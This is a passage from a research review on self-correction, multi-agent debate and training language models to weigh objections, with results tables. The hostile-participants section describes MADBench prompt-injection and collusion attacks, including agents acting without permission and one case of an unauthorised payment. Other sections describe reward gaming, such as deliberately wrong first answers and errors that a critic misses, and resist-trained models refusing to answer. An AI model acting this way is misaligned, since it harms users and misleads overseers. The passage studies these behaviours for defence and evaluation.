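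Bilal and colleagues plotted how often corrections changed answers from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Among individual solutions, some models in some rounds made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, which fits the earlier warning about self-correction. Final accuracy could still rise because the vote across solutions outweighed isolated losses. In one geometry problem, five of the eight solutions ended with the right answer, 28°, so the vote was correct. A sixth had reached 28° in the second and third rounds but changed to a wrong answer in the fourth, and the critic missed the error.

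The paper presents one of the five successful solutions as a case where the critic found a flaw and the model rebuilt its argument on a "valid geometric basis". But the critic's objection leads to the equation 124° + *x* + 90° = 180°, which would make the angle *x* negative, and the rebuilt argument treats the wrong pair of angles in an isosceles triangle as equal. The model therefore replaced one faulty argument with another in response to a wrong objection. Its answer was 28° both before and after, which is correct, so a benchmark counts this as a success, although anyone checking the reasoning would have to reject it.

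### Training models for discussion

RL with a verifiable reward usually trains a model to solve problems alone. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to weigh other answers. During training, the model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program selects two of them. In the more successful version of the method, one has the most common final answer and the other has the second most common. The model reads both and answers again. Its first and second attempts earn a reward if they match the reference answer.

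Liu and colleagues then had five copies of each trained model answer independently before discussing their answers for one round. The table gives the accuracy of a vote on the first answers and of a vote after the discussion, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary training: vote | Ordinary training: after discussion | Discussion practice: vote | Discussion practice: after discussion |
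|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

With ordinary training, discussion changed average accuracy by less than a point, which is close to what one would expect from Zhang and colleagues' work. After practice, discussion added between 1.7 and 4.9 points. The votes on first answers improved too, so the models also became better at working alone. Some of these gains may come from more training, since the practice can as much as double the number of answers the model writes for each question.

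The discussions produced ten answers per question and the votes only five. Liu and colleagues did not report a vote of ten, but a separate test included votes of 32. On AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B-Base with discussion practice scored 80.0% with a vote of five, 88.0% after discussion and 93.6% with a vote of 32. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, the scores were 33.3%, 37.9% and 43.4%. The comparison is rough because the two tests may have used different settings, but a vote of ten would presumably score between votes of five and 32, and could plausibly match the discussion. The gains from larger votes are also evidence against the claim by Bilal and colleagues that additional solutions add little.

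To explain when discussion should help, Liu and colleagues extend a mathematical model that Choi and colleagues proposed in 2025. It represents a copy's belief as weights on the possible answers. Suppose a copy has six of its ten units of weight on the right answer, so it gives that answer 60% of the time. It reads the answers of four peers that are also right 60% of the time, and adds one unit of weight to each peer's answer. On average, the right answer gains 2.4 units, so its share is 8.4 ÷ 14, which is still 60%. Counting the others' answers may raise or lower a particular copy's chance of being right, but it doesn't raise the average.

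Now suppose that the copy also examines the arguments and, as a result, adds two more units to the right answer. The share becomes 10.4 ÷ 16, or 65%. In general,

expected share after a round = share before + δ ÷ total weight after the round.

Here δ is the weight that the copy's own critique puts on the right answer, minus the weight it would put there if it divided its weight according to the copy's existing belief. In the example, δ is 2 − (0.6 × 2) = 0.8, and 0.8 ÷ 16 gives the five-point gain. Discussion therefore helps only to the extent that reading the arguments gives a model information beyond its existing belief. If persuasive mistakes mislead the model, δ is negative and discussion does harm.

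Total weight grows with every round, so the same δ has less effect each time. The copies also read increasingly similar material and their answers become more alike, which makes the final vote less useful. The experiments broadly fit this account, since accuracy on three of the four benchmarks rose in the early rounds and then declined.

### Hostile prompts and hostile participants

A discussion might still protect against hostile input, since one model can object to what another has been tricked into writing. Chern, Fan and Liu (2024) tested this in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, using 100 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies. They paired models and varied how harmful each one was by changing its instructions or using a different model. A classifier then estimated the probability that each reply was offensive.

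A version of Llama 2 without safety training, given harmful instructions, began with an average score of 0.62. After two rounds of reviewing its own replies, it scored 0.53. With an equally harmful partner, it ended between 0.52 and 0.53, and with a harmless partner it fell to 0.43. The benefit of a partner therefore seems to depend on what the partner writes, and discussion itself seems to add little to self-critique.

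The harmless partner, however, got worse, from 0.28 to 0.36. A developer with that model would have done better to use it alone. Chern and colleagues conclude that good influence was stronger than bad, but one of their pairs from the GPT-3 family showed the opposite. A neutral model with a harmful partner rose from 0.20 to 0.67, while the partner rose from 0.67 to 0.83. The models are old and the classifier was only moderately accurate, so small differences in these scores mean little, but the neutral model's increase was large.

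A participant can also be hostile. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Amayuelas and colleagues in which one hostile member of a group of three lowered accuracy by between 10 and nearly 40 percentage points. Accuracy can fall even if the hostile member persuades no one. Suppose again that three copies are each right 70% of the time on a question with two possible answers, and reach 78% by voting. If a hostile member replaces one of them and always votes for the wrong answer, the group is right only when both of the others are. That happens 49% of the time, a drop of 29 points.

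*MADBench* is a set of 3,958 tests built from 356 tasks, mostly run on GPT-4o. Some tests place hostile text in the task or in material the models consult, and others replace group members or tamper with the model that coordinates them. In one test, three members of a group of five colluded on a wrong answer. The group's final answer was then wrong on 28.3% of the tasks it had answered correctly without the attack. Only 3.26% of the honest members who began with the right answer switched to a wrong one.

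A plain majority vote would have failed every time, because the three hostile members would have outvoted the two honest ones. In *MADBench*, a coordinating model reads the final responses and decides. It must often have sided with the honest minority, unless some of the hostile members did not act out their assigned role. Together with the low rate of switching, this suggests that who makes the final decision can matter more than whether the honest members resist persuasion.

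The benchmark also compares attacks on a group of models with attacks on a single model. When an attacker planted false material in the documents consulted for factual questions, the attack succeeded 74% as often against the group as against a single model. But the group was more vulnerable when the models could act as well as answer. When files or emails contained hostile text, at least one model in the group read or changed something without permission 1.2 to 3 times as often as a single model did, depending on the attacker's aim.

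Part of that increase is arithmetic. If each of five independent models has a 20% chance of taking a forbidden action, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. A vote can overrule a wrong answer, but it can't reverse an action that one of the models has already taken. In one case, hostile text led to an unauthorised payment when several models worked as a group, but not when a single model worked alone.

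### What agreement is worth

Agreement among five models would be strong evidence if their errors were independent. With two possible answers and models that are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous group of five would be right about 98.6% of the time. If the five always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every question and still be right only 70% of the time. Someone who saw only that they agreed could not tell which situation they were in.

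In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu and colleagues derive a rough measure of how much a group loses when its members think alike. A group of *N* models counts as

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their answers. If ρ is 0.5, five models count as about 1.7 and a hundred count as about two. Adding more models can never raise the number above 1 ÷ ρ.

The measure comes from a limit on how often a vote can go wrong, and it assumes that the right answer is each model's most likely answer. That assumption fails when the models share a misconception. If every model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, adding more votes makes that answer more likely to win. Self-critique has a similar weakness, since a misconception that leads a model to a wrong answer will tend to make it accept that answer when checking its own work.

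Using different models helps with mistakes that only some of them make. Zhang and colleagues sorted questions by which of their two models could solve them. Discussion between the two models improved accuracy mainly on questions that only one could solve, and accuracy was low on questions that neither could solve. A group can therefore spread a right answer that one member has, but this experiment gives little reason to expect it to find one that no member has.

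Discussion can make agreement between models less informative. If three models favour one answer and two favour another, the two may switch to the majority's answer, and the final unanimity then hides the original split. Expressions of agreement are even less informative. In Qian's experiment, an instruction about tone changed them drastically but had almost no effect on which options the models chose. A developer who wants to know how far to trust a group should therefore keep the independent first answers and the reason for any later change. If one model answers that 221 is prime and changes its answer when another writes 221 = 13 × 17, their agreement is well founded, but the multiplication would be just as convincing if the first model had rejected it.

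## Training a model against its own objections

Discussion and self-critique usually use models without further training, and those models are often bad at telling a sound objection from an unsound one. Abbasloo and Cheng, both at Microsoft Research, tried to train this ability directly. In their method, Self-Disagreement, a model answers a question, argues against its own answer, judges whether the argument is sound and answers again. Training rewards both correct answers and correct judgments.

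This is the most direct test so far of whether training a model with objections makes its answers hold up better than training it for correctness. The results are encouraging, but they come from a single preprint on small models, and some of its measures also reward a model for keeping its answer regardless of the objection.

### One training step

Suppose the question is whether 221 is prime. The model first answers as it would for a user, perhaps that 221 is 13 × 17 and so is not prime. The same model then receives the question and this answer in a fresh context, with an instruction to dispute the reasoning even if it appears correct. It might claim that 13 × 17 is 231, and that 221 is therefore prime. It doesn't see the reference answer, so it can't limit its objections to wrong answers. Finally, the model returns to its first role, reads the objection, and must judge whether the objection's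 answer is correct before giving its own final answer.

A program then compares the two answers and the ruling with the reference answer, and adds up the reward.

| What happened | Reward |
|---|---|
| The first answer was right | +1 |
| The ruling on the objection was right | +0.4 |
| The final answer was right | +1, or +2 if the first answer and the objection were both wrong |
| The model gave up a right first answer and ended up wrong | −0.5 |
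| The model refused a right objection and ended up wrong | −0.5 |
| The program could not read the first answer or the ruling | −0.75 in place of everything else |

If the first answer is right and the objection wrong, keeping the answer scores 2.4 points and giving it up scores 0.5. If the first answer is wrong and the objection right, accepting the objection scores 1.4 points and refusing it scores −0.5. The better choice is worth 1.9 points more in both cases, so the model gains as much from keeping a right answer as from giving up a wrong one. The model repeats this exchange eight times for each question, and training pushes it towards the exchanges that scored above the average of the eight.

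Abbasloo and Cheng made the two penalties equal because penalising only the loss of right answers would encourage the model never to change its answer. This is reasonable, but their experiments don't show that the equality matters much for accuracy. In one training run they removed the penalty for rejecting a correct objection and made a few other changes to the reward. The model's accuracy after challenge was 71.9%, compared with 72.2% under the full reward, a difference of one question out of 327.

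A model could try to exploit this reward in two ways. It could write objections that are easy to dismiss, but it has no direct incentive to do so because the objections earn no reward and are ignored in training. It could also give a wrong first answer on purpose and correct it later, which Abbasloo and Cheng had seen in their earlier runs. Under the final reward, a model that reaches the right answer after two wrong ones earns 2.4 points, the same as one that was right throughout, so it gains nothing by starting with a wrong answer. First-answer accuracy did not fall during training.

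The training questions came from eight datasets covering mathematics, science, code and general reasoning. Abbasloo and Cheng kept only the questions that the untrained model got right in more than 5% and at most 60% of attempts, which left 476 of 2,629. On easier questions most objections would be wrong, and on harder ones the model would rarely have a right answer to defend. The model practised on many good and bad objections. Across 256,000 exchanges, the objection's final answer was right 43% of the time when the model's first answer was right and 38% of the time when the first answer was wrong.

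### The probe and the rival methods

Abbasloo and Cheng's test, the disagreement probe, uses 327 questions and 17 challengers. The questions come from the same eight datasets as the training questions but don't overlap with them. Fifteen of the challengers are other models, from small open ones to frontier systems such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two are the trained model itself and its untrained version.

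The untrained Qwen3-8B gave up 46.7% of its right answers when the objection was wrong. Lee found that the same model gave up only 12.6% when the user expressed doubt without an argument and the model had room for a long reply. Lee used different questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a worked argument for a wrong answer is much harder to withstand than doubt alone.

Four other training methods used the same questions and the same program for checking answers:

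- Accuracy-only training rewards a single answer if it is right.
- Second-pass training has the model reread its answer and answer again, with a penalty for abandoning a right answer.
- Self-judging has the model rule on its own answer before answering again, and rewards correct rulings.
- SCoRe, a method from Google DeepMind, trains a model to correct its own mistakes without an opposing argument.

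Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, developed SCoRe because models were bad at correcting themselves. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to look for a possible error in its solutions to competition mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. The model changed 15.8% of the solutions from right to wrong and 4.6% from wrong to right. Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections did little to help. The models often learned to write a better first answer and then leave it almost unchanged, which Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse.

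SCoRe tries to prevent this in two stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, with a large bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and an equally large penalty for the reverse. SCoRe turned an 11.2-point loss in accuracy from first to second attempt into a gain of about 4.4 points, an improvement of 15.6 points.

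Abbasloo and Cheng also gave the untrained models more computation. In one condition, a model wrote 64 final answers after reading the objection, and the most common one counted as its answer. In the other, called self-reflection, the model reviewed its final answer once more.

### Accuracy before and after an objection

The table gives average accuracy on nine public benchmarks not used in training. Each model had to respond to its own objection.

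| Training | Qwen3-8B: first answer | Qwen3-8B: after objection | Gemma-2 9B: first answer | Gemma-2 9B: after objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 50.0% | 27.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy only | 54.1% | 50.1% | 37.0% | 23.1% |
| Second pass | 54.2% | 50.8% | 36.9% | 28.5% |
| Self-judging | 54.9% | 52.4% | 37.1% | 29.3% |
| SCoRe | 55.3% | 53.2% | 32.9% | 31.5% |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6% | 55.9% | 36.9% | 37.8% |

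Self-Disagreement raised accuracy after an objection from 50.0% to 55.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 19.9% to 37.8% on Gemma-2 9B. The comparison with accuracy-only training is clearest on Gemma, where both methods produced equally good first answers. When the models then argued with themselves, the one trained only for accuracy lost 13.9 points, while the one trained with Self-Disagreement gained 0.9.

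Even after training, arguing with itself improved a model's answers by less than a point on average, so the training mainly stopped self-criticism from making them worse. The trained Qwen model's first answers are about as accurate as SCoRe's (55.6% against 55.3%), so the extra training is useful to a developer if somebody is going to dispute the answer.

The untrained models gained little from more computation. The vote among 64 answers reached 52.2% on Qwen3-8B and 23.1% on Gemma-2 9B, and self-reflection reached 50.1% and 18.2%. But all 64 answers came after the objection, which may already have made them worse. Abbasloo and Cheng did not report a vote among first answers, the obvious alternative for a developer with the same amount of computation.

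The trained models might have done well against their own objections only because those objections had become weaker. To rule this out, Abbasloo and Cheng took the untrained model's first answers, had two outside models write objections to them, and gave every model the same disputes.

| Model and challenger | Untrained: hold / yield | Self-Disagreement: hold / yield | Accuracy after challenge: untrained | Accuracy after challenge: Self-Disagreement |
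|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31% / 97% | 78% / 73% | 52.3% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% / 91% | 63% / 70% | 49.4% | 55.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7% / 99% | 63% / 75% | 52.9% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% / 95% | 45% / 80% | 43.2% | 49.5% |

Self-Disagreement raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points, while no other method raised it by more than 1.4. This is strong evidence that the decisions changed, because the first answers and the objections could not have changed.

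This result is weaker evidence that Self-Disagreement is the best way to train such decisions, because none of the four rival training methods had shown the model an opposing argument. They also hadn't used the instruction to rule on an objection, which every model received in the test. Removing that instruction didn't improve the rival models' results, so the unfamiliar format probably doesn't explain why they did worse. But Self-Disagreement had trained its model on opposing arguments, and models usually do better on tasks they were trained for.

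The improvement also lasted through repeated objections. Over three rounds on the probe, each model wrote a new objection to its latest answer. The trained Qwen model was right in every round on 70.0% of questions, compared with 50.2% for the untrained model and 53.9% for the best rival. For Gemma, the corresponding figures were 48.1%, 6.5% and 26.0%.

### Better first answers or better decisions

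A model can end up right more often because its first answers are better, or because it makes better decisions once somebody objects. Abbasloo and Cheng separate the two by sorting every case into the four situations described earlier, in which the model, the challenger, both or neither are right. The change in accuracy after challenge is then the sum of two terms:

- better situations: the change in how often each situation occurs × the untrained model's success rate in it
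- better decisions: how often each situation occurs for the trained model × the change in its success rate

Both are sums over the four situations, in percentage points of accuracy on the probe.

| Training | Qwen3-8B: situations | Qwen3-8B: decisions | Gemma-2 9B: situations | Gemma-2 9B: decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | +1.01 | −1.32 | +1.42 | −2.50 |
| Second pass | +0.81 | −1.58 | +1.96 | −1.07 |
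| Self-judging | +1.65 | −1.03 | +1.73 | −0.44 |
| SCoRe | +0.85 | −1.29 | +1.80 | +0.17 |
| Self-Disagreement | +1.26 | +11.08 | +0.54 | +14.83 |

Accuracy-only training improved the first answers slightly and made the decisions slightly worse. Abbasloo and Cheng saw the same pattern over 290 training steps of one accuracy-only run. The share of correct first answers rose from 67.6% to 71.4%, but the share of correct answers that the model gave up under challenge also rose, from 31.8% to 38.9%. Individual checkpoints fluctuated a lot, but the upward trend was statistically clear.

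A model could raise its figure in the decisions column by ignoring every objection, so a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that Self-Disagreement taught the models better judgment. On the probe, the trained Qwen model's first answers were right 72.9% of the time. If it had kept all of them, the formula would have given it about 8.2 points for better decisions. It actually ended at 75.8% and got 11.1 points. A model with no judgment could therefore have gotten roughly three-quarters of those points, because the untrained Qwen model abandoned so many right answers.

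The evidence of judgment is stronger for Gemma. If it had ignored every objection, its accuracy would have risen by about 5.8 points to 58.4%. Its accuracy instead rose by 14.8 points to 67.4%, so taking objections into account added nine points.

Neither model learned to find the correct answer when the first answer and the objection were both wrong. The trained Qwen model was right in 4.3% of these cases, compared with 3.5% before training. Gemma's rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, although the untrained Gemma model faced more of these cases and some of them were probably easier. Doubling the reward for correct answers in these cases seems to have had little effect. Group discussion seemed to have the same limit.

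It is also unclear how far the findings extend to larger models. Accuracy-only training here used 476 questions, far fewer than AI companies use. When Abbasloo and Cheng applied the same method to four more models, the benefit varied widely. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy after facing its own objections rose from 53.0% to 68.1%. Qwen3-14B's rose only from 71.1% to 73.4%, because before training it gave up a right answer on just 1.8% of questions. Some models may already have most of the ability to keep right answers under objection without special training.

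### What the training costs

On the probe, Self-Disagreement raised the hold rate from 53.3% to 88.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 25.1% to 89.5% on Gemma-2 9B. The yield rate fell from 84.1% to 53.3% on Qwen and from 93.2% to 55.4% on Gemma. After training, both models rejected nearly half of the objections they should have accepted.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the model is the side that is right. Let *p* be the share of disputes in which the model is right and the challenger wrong, and suppose that in all the others the challenger is right and the model wrong. If the rates stay fixed, the trained Qwen model does better when

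*p* × (88.9 − 53.3) > (1 − *p*) × (84.1 − 53.3),

which means *p* has to be above about 46%. For Gemma, the same calculation gives about 37%.

The probe was fairly favorable to the trained models in this respect. In disputes where exactly one side was right, the untrained Qwen model was right 71% of the time and the untrained Gemma model 45%. The outcome could be very different outside this probe.

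| Share of disputes in which Qwen3-8B is right | Untrained: right at the end | Self-Disagreement: right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 59% | 82% |
| 46% | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 78% | 60% |

A user who objects only after checking the answer could easily produce the result in the last row. Even fairly casual users might push a model below the threshold. In the earlier example, users questioned wrong answers four times as often as right ones, and the model was right in only about 37% of disputes. At that share, the trained Qwen model would be right about 66% of the time and the untrained one about 73%, if the users had the right answer whenever the model was wrong. Gemma would be close to its break-even point.

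The rates would not stay fixed, since they depend on the questions and on how well the challenger argues. They also come from slightly different disputes before and after training, because each model defended its own first answers. When Abbasloo and Cheng gave both versions the untrained model's answers and the objections to them, the trained Qwen model held 89.4% of the time and yielded 58.3%, and the trained Gemma model held 89.4% and yielded 63.0%. These rates put the thresholds at about 42% and 32%, somewhat more favourable to the training.

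The drawback of this training appeared against the strongest challengers. Against GPT-5 mini, the trained Qwen model scored 75.6% and the untrained one 51.4%. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers were much more often right, the gap narrowed, with the trained model at 80.6% and the untrained one at 77.1%. The trained Gemma model scored 72.3% against GPT-5.6 Sol, four points below the untrained model, which tended to accept whatever it was told.

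Developers can adjust this trade-off. When Abbasloo and Cheng raised the penalty for refusing a right objection from 0.5 to 2, the trained Qwen model held 84.1% of the time and yielded 64.8%. The average of the two rates hardly changed. A developer who expects well-informed objections could choose the heavier penalty, but would need to estimate roughly how often objections will be right.

### Whether the models learned to discriminate

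A drop in the yield rate is what one would expect from a model that had simply become stubborn. Abbasloo and Cheng argue that theirs had not, and their first piece of evidence is an odds ratio. With *h* for the hold rate and *y* for the yield rate, it is

odds ratio = *h* ÷ (1 − *h*) × *y* ÷ (1 − *y*).

A model that switched at random would score 1, however often it switched. If it switched 10% of the time, its hold rate would be 90% (odds of 9) and its yield rate 10% (odds of 1/9), and 9 × 1/9 is 1. Qwen3-8B scored 6.0 before training and 9.1 after, and Gemma-2 9B went from 4.6 to 10.6. Both trained models were therefore much more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one, and the difference was larger than before training.

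How much judgment improved depends on the measure. The sum of the hold and yield rates, which would be 100% with random switching, rose from 118% to 145% on Gemma but only from 137% to 142% on Qwen. The odds ratio gives more weight to improvements near the top of the scale, such as a hold rate close to 90%. On identical disputes, the average of the two rates rose by 17.2 points for Gemma and 5.1 for Qwen, and neither increase appears to be due to chance. The improvement was large on Gemma and modest on Qwen, where much of the change was a shift from yielding towards holding.

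If the training had only made the models more reluctant to change their answers, instructing an untrained model to be more reluctant should have the same effect. Abbasloo and Cheng tested this with instructions of increasing strength. The strongest was to change the first answer only if the objection "proves beyond doubt that it is wrong". The untrained Qwen model's hold rate rose only from 53.4% to 59.5%, and Gemma's from 24.8% to 30.9%. The trained models still had the better average of the two rates.

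They also added a numerical bias towards the first answer as the untrained model wrote its final one, and increased the bias until the model switched as rarely as the trained model did. With the two outside challengers, the trained Qwen model still ended up right more often by 12.4 and 8.3 points, and the trained Gemma model by 7.5 and 4.4. This is probably the best evidence against plain stubbornness, because the trained and untrained models changed equally many answers, but the trained ones made better choices about which to change. The bias is a crude tool, though, because it acts after the model has written its reasoning, so it can't lead an untrained model that has just argued for yielding to reconsider.

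Lee's experiments offer a possible reason why training can separate correcting wrong answers from abandoning right ones. Lee trained a simple classifier on a model's internal state to predict which wrong answers the model would correct, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. This worked on all three models tested, including Qwen3-8B, when replies had to be short, which suggests that a single tendency to change answers was behind both behaviours. When the model could finish its reasoning, the classifier added nothing to what the model's confidence already predicted. Abbasloo and Cheng allowed up to 4,096 tokens per reply, enough for their models to examine an objection before deciding.

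Three frontier models also judged the reasoning in the replies. They were not told which model had written each reply or what the right answer was. They found no genuine reasoning in any of the 121 cases they read in which an untrained model gave up a right answer. They also judged 20.2% of the untrained models' defences to be thoughtless, against 12.6% of the comparable replies from trained models. The judges could only assess what the models wrote, so they may have credited defences that were persuasive but unsound.

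### Whether the objection needs content, or a better critic

Two variants of the training on Qwen3-8B changed the source of the objections. The first responded to every answer with the same vague objection, taken from the opening example about 221. Accuracy after an objection rose by 2.7 points on the nine benchmarks, compared with 5.9 for full Self-Disagreement. Nearly half of the benefit therefore came from practice at being contradicted, with no argument to assess.

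Abbasloo and Cheng conclude that the rest of the benefit requires an objection with real content. This is plausible, but the variant also removed correct objections. The fixed text proposes no answer, so the program always counted it as wrong, and the model could always earn the reward for its ruling by rejecting it. The missing 3.2 points might come from the lack of arguments, the lack of correct objections, or both.

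In the second variant, the larger Qwen3-14B wrote the objections. The gain was 5.1 points, statistically indistinguishable from the 5.9 points gained with the model's own objections. A model can apparently learn as much from its own objections as from those of a somewhat stronger critic, and using its own is cheaper because the developer doesn't have to run a second model. But Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the trained model and is less than twice its size. A critic that is far more capable, or that makes different kinds of mistakes, might produce a larger gain.

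The reward for correct rulings also does less than one might expect. Abbasloo and Cheng trained a version of Qwen3-8B that had to rule on the objection but earned nothing for ruling correctly. With identical disputes, it held 83.2% of the time and yielded 65.9% of the time. Its average of 74.6% was slightly higher than the full method's 73.8%, though the odds ratio favours the full method. Rewarding the ruling certainly made the model hold more often, but it is doubtful whether it made the model better at telling the two kinds of objection apart.

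All of these experiments need questions with reference answers that a program can compare with the model's answers. In a dispute over a legal argument or the summary of a report, no such program could determine which side was right, so the model could not earn these rewards.

### Earlier training to resist and accept persuasion

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had already trained models in both directions. They had two small models discuss trivia questions. At each turn, the models wrote several alternative replies, some persuasive, some accepting and some resistant, so each discussion branched. A reply scored a point if its answer was right, plus all the points of the replies that followed from it. They then trained a model to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative replies, using equal numbers of cases for resisting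 and accepting.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained models on only one kind of case. They tested all the models on new discussions. In half of these, the model faced arguments against a right answer, and in the other half it was offered a right answer to replace a wrong one.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right answers kept | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong answers corrected | Llama 3.1 70B: right answers kept | Llama 3.1 70B: wrong answers corrected |
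|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accepting only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resisting only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Models trained only to resist became very hard to correct. The 70B model did not even keep more of its right answers, and after some training runs it refused to answer questions at all. These failures support Abbasloo and Cheng's decision to penalise both kinds of mistake.

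Balanced training, by contrast, increased the share of right answers that models kept without reducing the share of wrong answers they corrected. It also protected the 70B model against doubt expressed without a reason. When a user wrote "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the trained model's stayed at about 73%. The reduced yielding under Self-Disagreement may therefore be avoidable.

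Trivia is an easier case, however, because a model can often recognise the right answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 95.9% accuracy whether their 8B model would switch answers, using only the probabilities the model gave to its current answer and the rival one. The model appears to have learned to choose the more plausible answer, which doesn't require finding the flaw in an argument.

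Abbasloo and Cheng tested the released 8B model on their own probe, with objections from Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Its hold rate was 15.1 points higher than the original Llama model's and its yield rate was 14.7 points lower, so the average of the two barely changed. A Llama model trained with Self-Disagreement averaged 5.7 points higher. The comparison doesn't establish which method is better, because the two used different training data and the probe's questions resemble those that Self-Disagreement trains on. But it suggests that balanced judgment learned on trivia may not carry over to problems that take several steps to solve.

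## Training against a critic whose objections are checked

Self-Disagreement depends on reference answers, which don't exist for a biography or for a program that must handle every possible input. Both have to meet many requirements, and checking them all may be slow or impossible. In *RLAC*, the critic therefore names only the requirement that the writing model, or generator, has most likely broken. An external checker decides whether the objection is true, and the critic gets no reward for a persuasive objection that is false.

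### From every requirement to the worst one

Let R(*s*, *a*, *c*) be 1 if output *a* meets requirement *c* of task *s*, and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the results for all requirements gives 1 for a fully correct output and 0 for any other. Taking the smallest result gives the same number, because a single 0 makes both of them 0:

fully correct = product of R(*s*, *a*, *c*) over all *c* = minimum of R(*s*, *a*, *c*) over all *c*.

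This saves no work yet, since finding the minimum still means checking every requirement. RLAC gives the search to a critic, which reads the task and the output and proposes one requirement. Training pushes the generator to raise the average result and the critic to lower it:

maximum over generators, minimum over critics, of the average of R(*s*, *a*, *c*).

This contest has the same solution as the original problem only under strong assumptions. The critic must find a broken requirement whenever there is one and must never invent requirements, and the checker must make no mistakes.

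Real critics miss faults. If a critic catches a share *q* of the faulty outputs, the generator's average reward is

share fully correct + share faulty × (1 − *q*).

A generator that is fully correct 30% of the time would earn an average reward of 0.72 against a critic that catches 40% of faulty outputs. It could earn more by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that this critic misses. RLAC keeps training the critic so that the second strategy stops working.

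Suppose the task is to write a program that returns the average of a list of numbers, or 0 if the list is empty. The generator's program divides the sum by the length. It passes ten visible tests, none of which uses an empty list, so training on those tests would give it full reward. In RLAC, the generator's reward depends on the input the critic proposes.

| Critic's input | Right output | Program's output | Generator's reward | Critic's reward |
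|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 4, 9] | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| [ ] | 0 | crashes | 0 | 1 |

The broken program still gets the reward with the first input but not with the second. The generator writes eight programs for each problem, and training makes those that passed more likely and those that failed less likely. Once most of its programs handle empty lists, the critic gets little reward for proposing one and has to look for another fault.

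### Biographies with fewer mistakes

For the factual-writing experiment, the researchers took 170 people from a Wikipedia dataset and kept 50 for testing. The generator and the critic started as the same model. The critic had to give a sentence's number and state, in at most eight words, a false claim that the sentence made. The checker first confirmed that the sentence made the claim, so that the critic couldn't win by inventing one, and then compared the claim with Wikipedia.

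The main measure was FactScore, which splits a text into individual claims, checks each against Wikipedia and reports the share that are right. A biography with 24 right claims and three wrong ones scores 0.89. FactScore doesn't penalise omissions, so a writer can raise the score by leaving out doubtful claims. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B when it wrote eight sentences.

| Training | Right facts | Wrong facts | FactScore | Checks during training |
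|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | none |
| Fixed reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | none |
| Checking every fact (FactTune-FS) | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC produced about 0.8 fewer wrong facts per biography than checking every fact did, but also about 0.8 fewer right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a false statement is than a missing one. RLAC more clearly reduced the number of checks, needing 5.7 times fewer for eight-sentence biographies and 4.4 times fewer for four-sentence ones, because longer texts have more facts to check. These figures exclude the compute used to train and run the critic, a second model as large as the generator.

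FactScore also served as both the checker in training and the measure in the test. If it wrongly accepts certain kinds of claim, the generator could learn to write more of them and raise its score without becoming more accurate.

The biographies remain far from the stated objective, under which an output is correct only if it contains no mistakes. If errors were independent, about 4% of biographies with 27 claims, each 88.9% likely to be right, would have no mistakes. Errors probably cluster, so the true share may be higher, but it can't be high when biographies average three mistakes each.

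A perfect critic, which the derivation assumes, would have stalled the training. The method learns only by comparing outputs that passed with outputs that failed, and the untrained model makes about 12 mistakes per biography, so a perfect critic would fail nearly every biography. A fallible critic passes a biography with three mistakes more often than one with twelve, so the generator can learn to make fewer mistakes.

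In an experiment with the smaller Qwen3-4B, the researchers also kept the critic fixed instead of training it. The model's FactScore was slightly higher with the fixed critic (0.825) than with the trained one (0.817). *RLAC* calls the fixed critic's result superficial because the biographies contained less. They had 17.77 right facts and 3.77 wrong ones, compared with 21.58 and 4.84 with the trained critic. The objection about content is fair, but training the critic didn't make the average claim more reliable.

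Training made the critic better at finding mistakes. By the later rounds, about 40% of the claims that the trained critic disputed failed the check, against about 19% for the fixed critic. About 18% of all the claims in each set of biographies were wrong, so the fixed critic did hardly better than picking claims at random would, while the trained critic did about twice as well as random picking. The comparison with random picking is rough, because the critics' figures come from training and the error rates from the test.

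### Programs under ordinary and stricter tests

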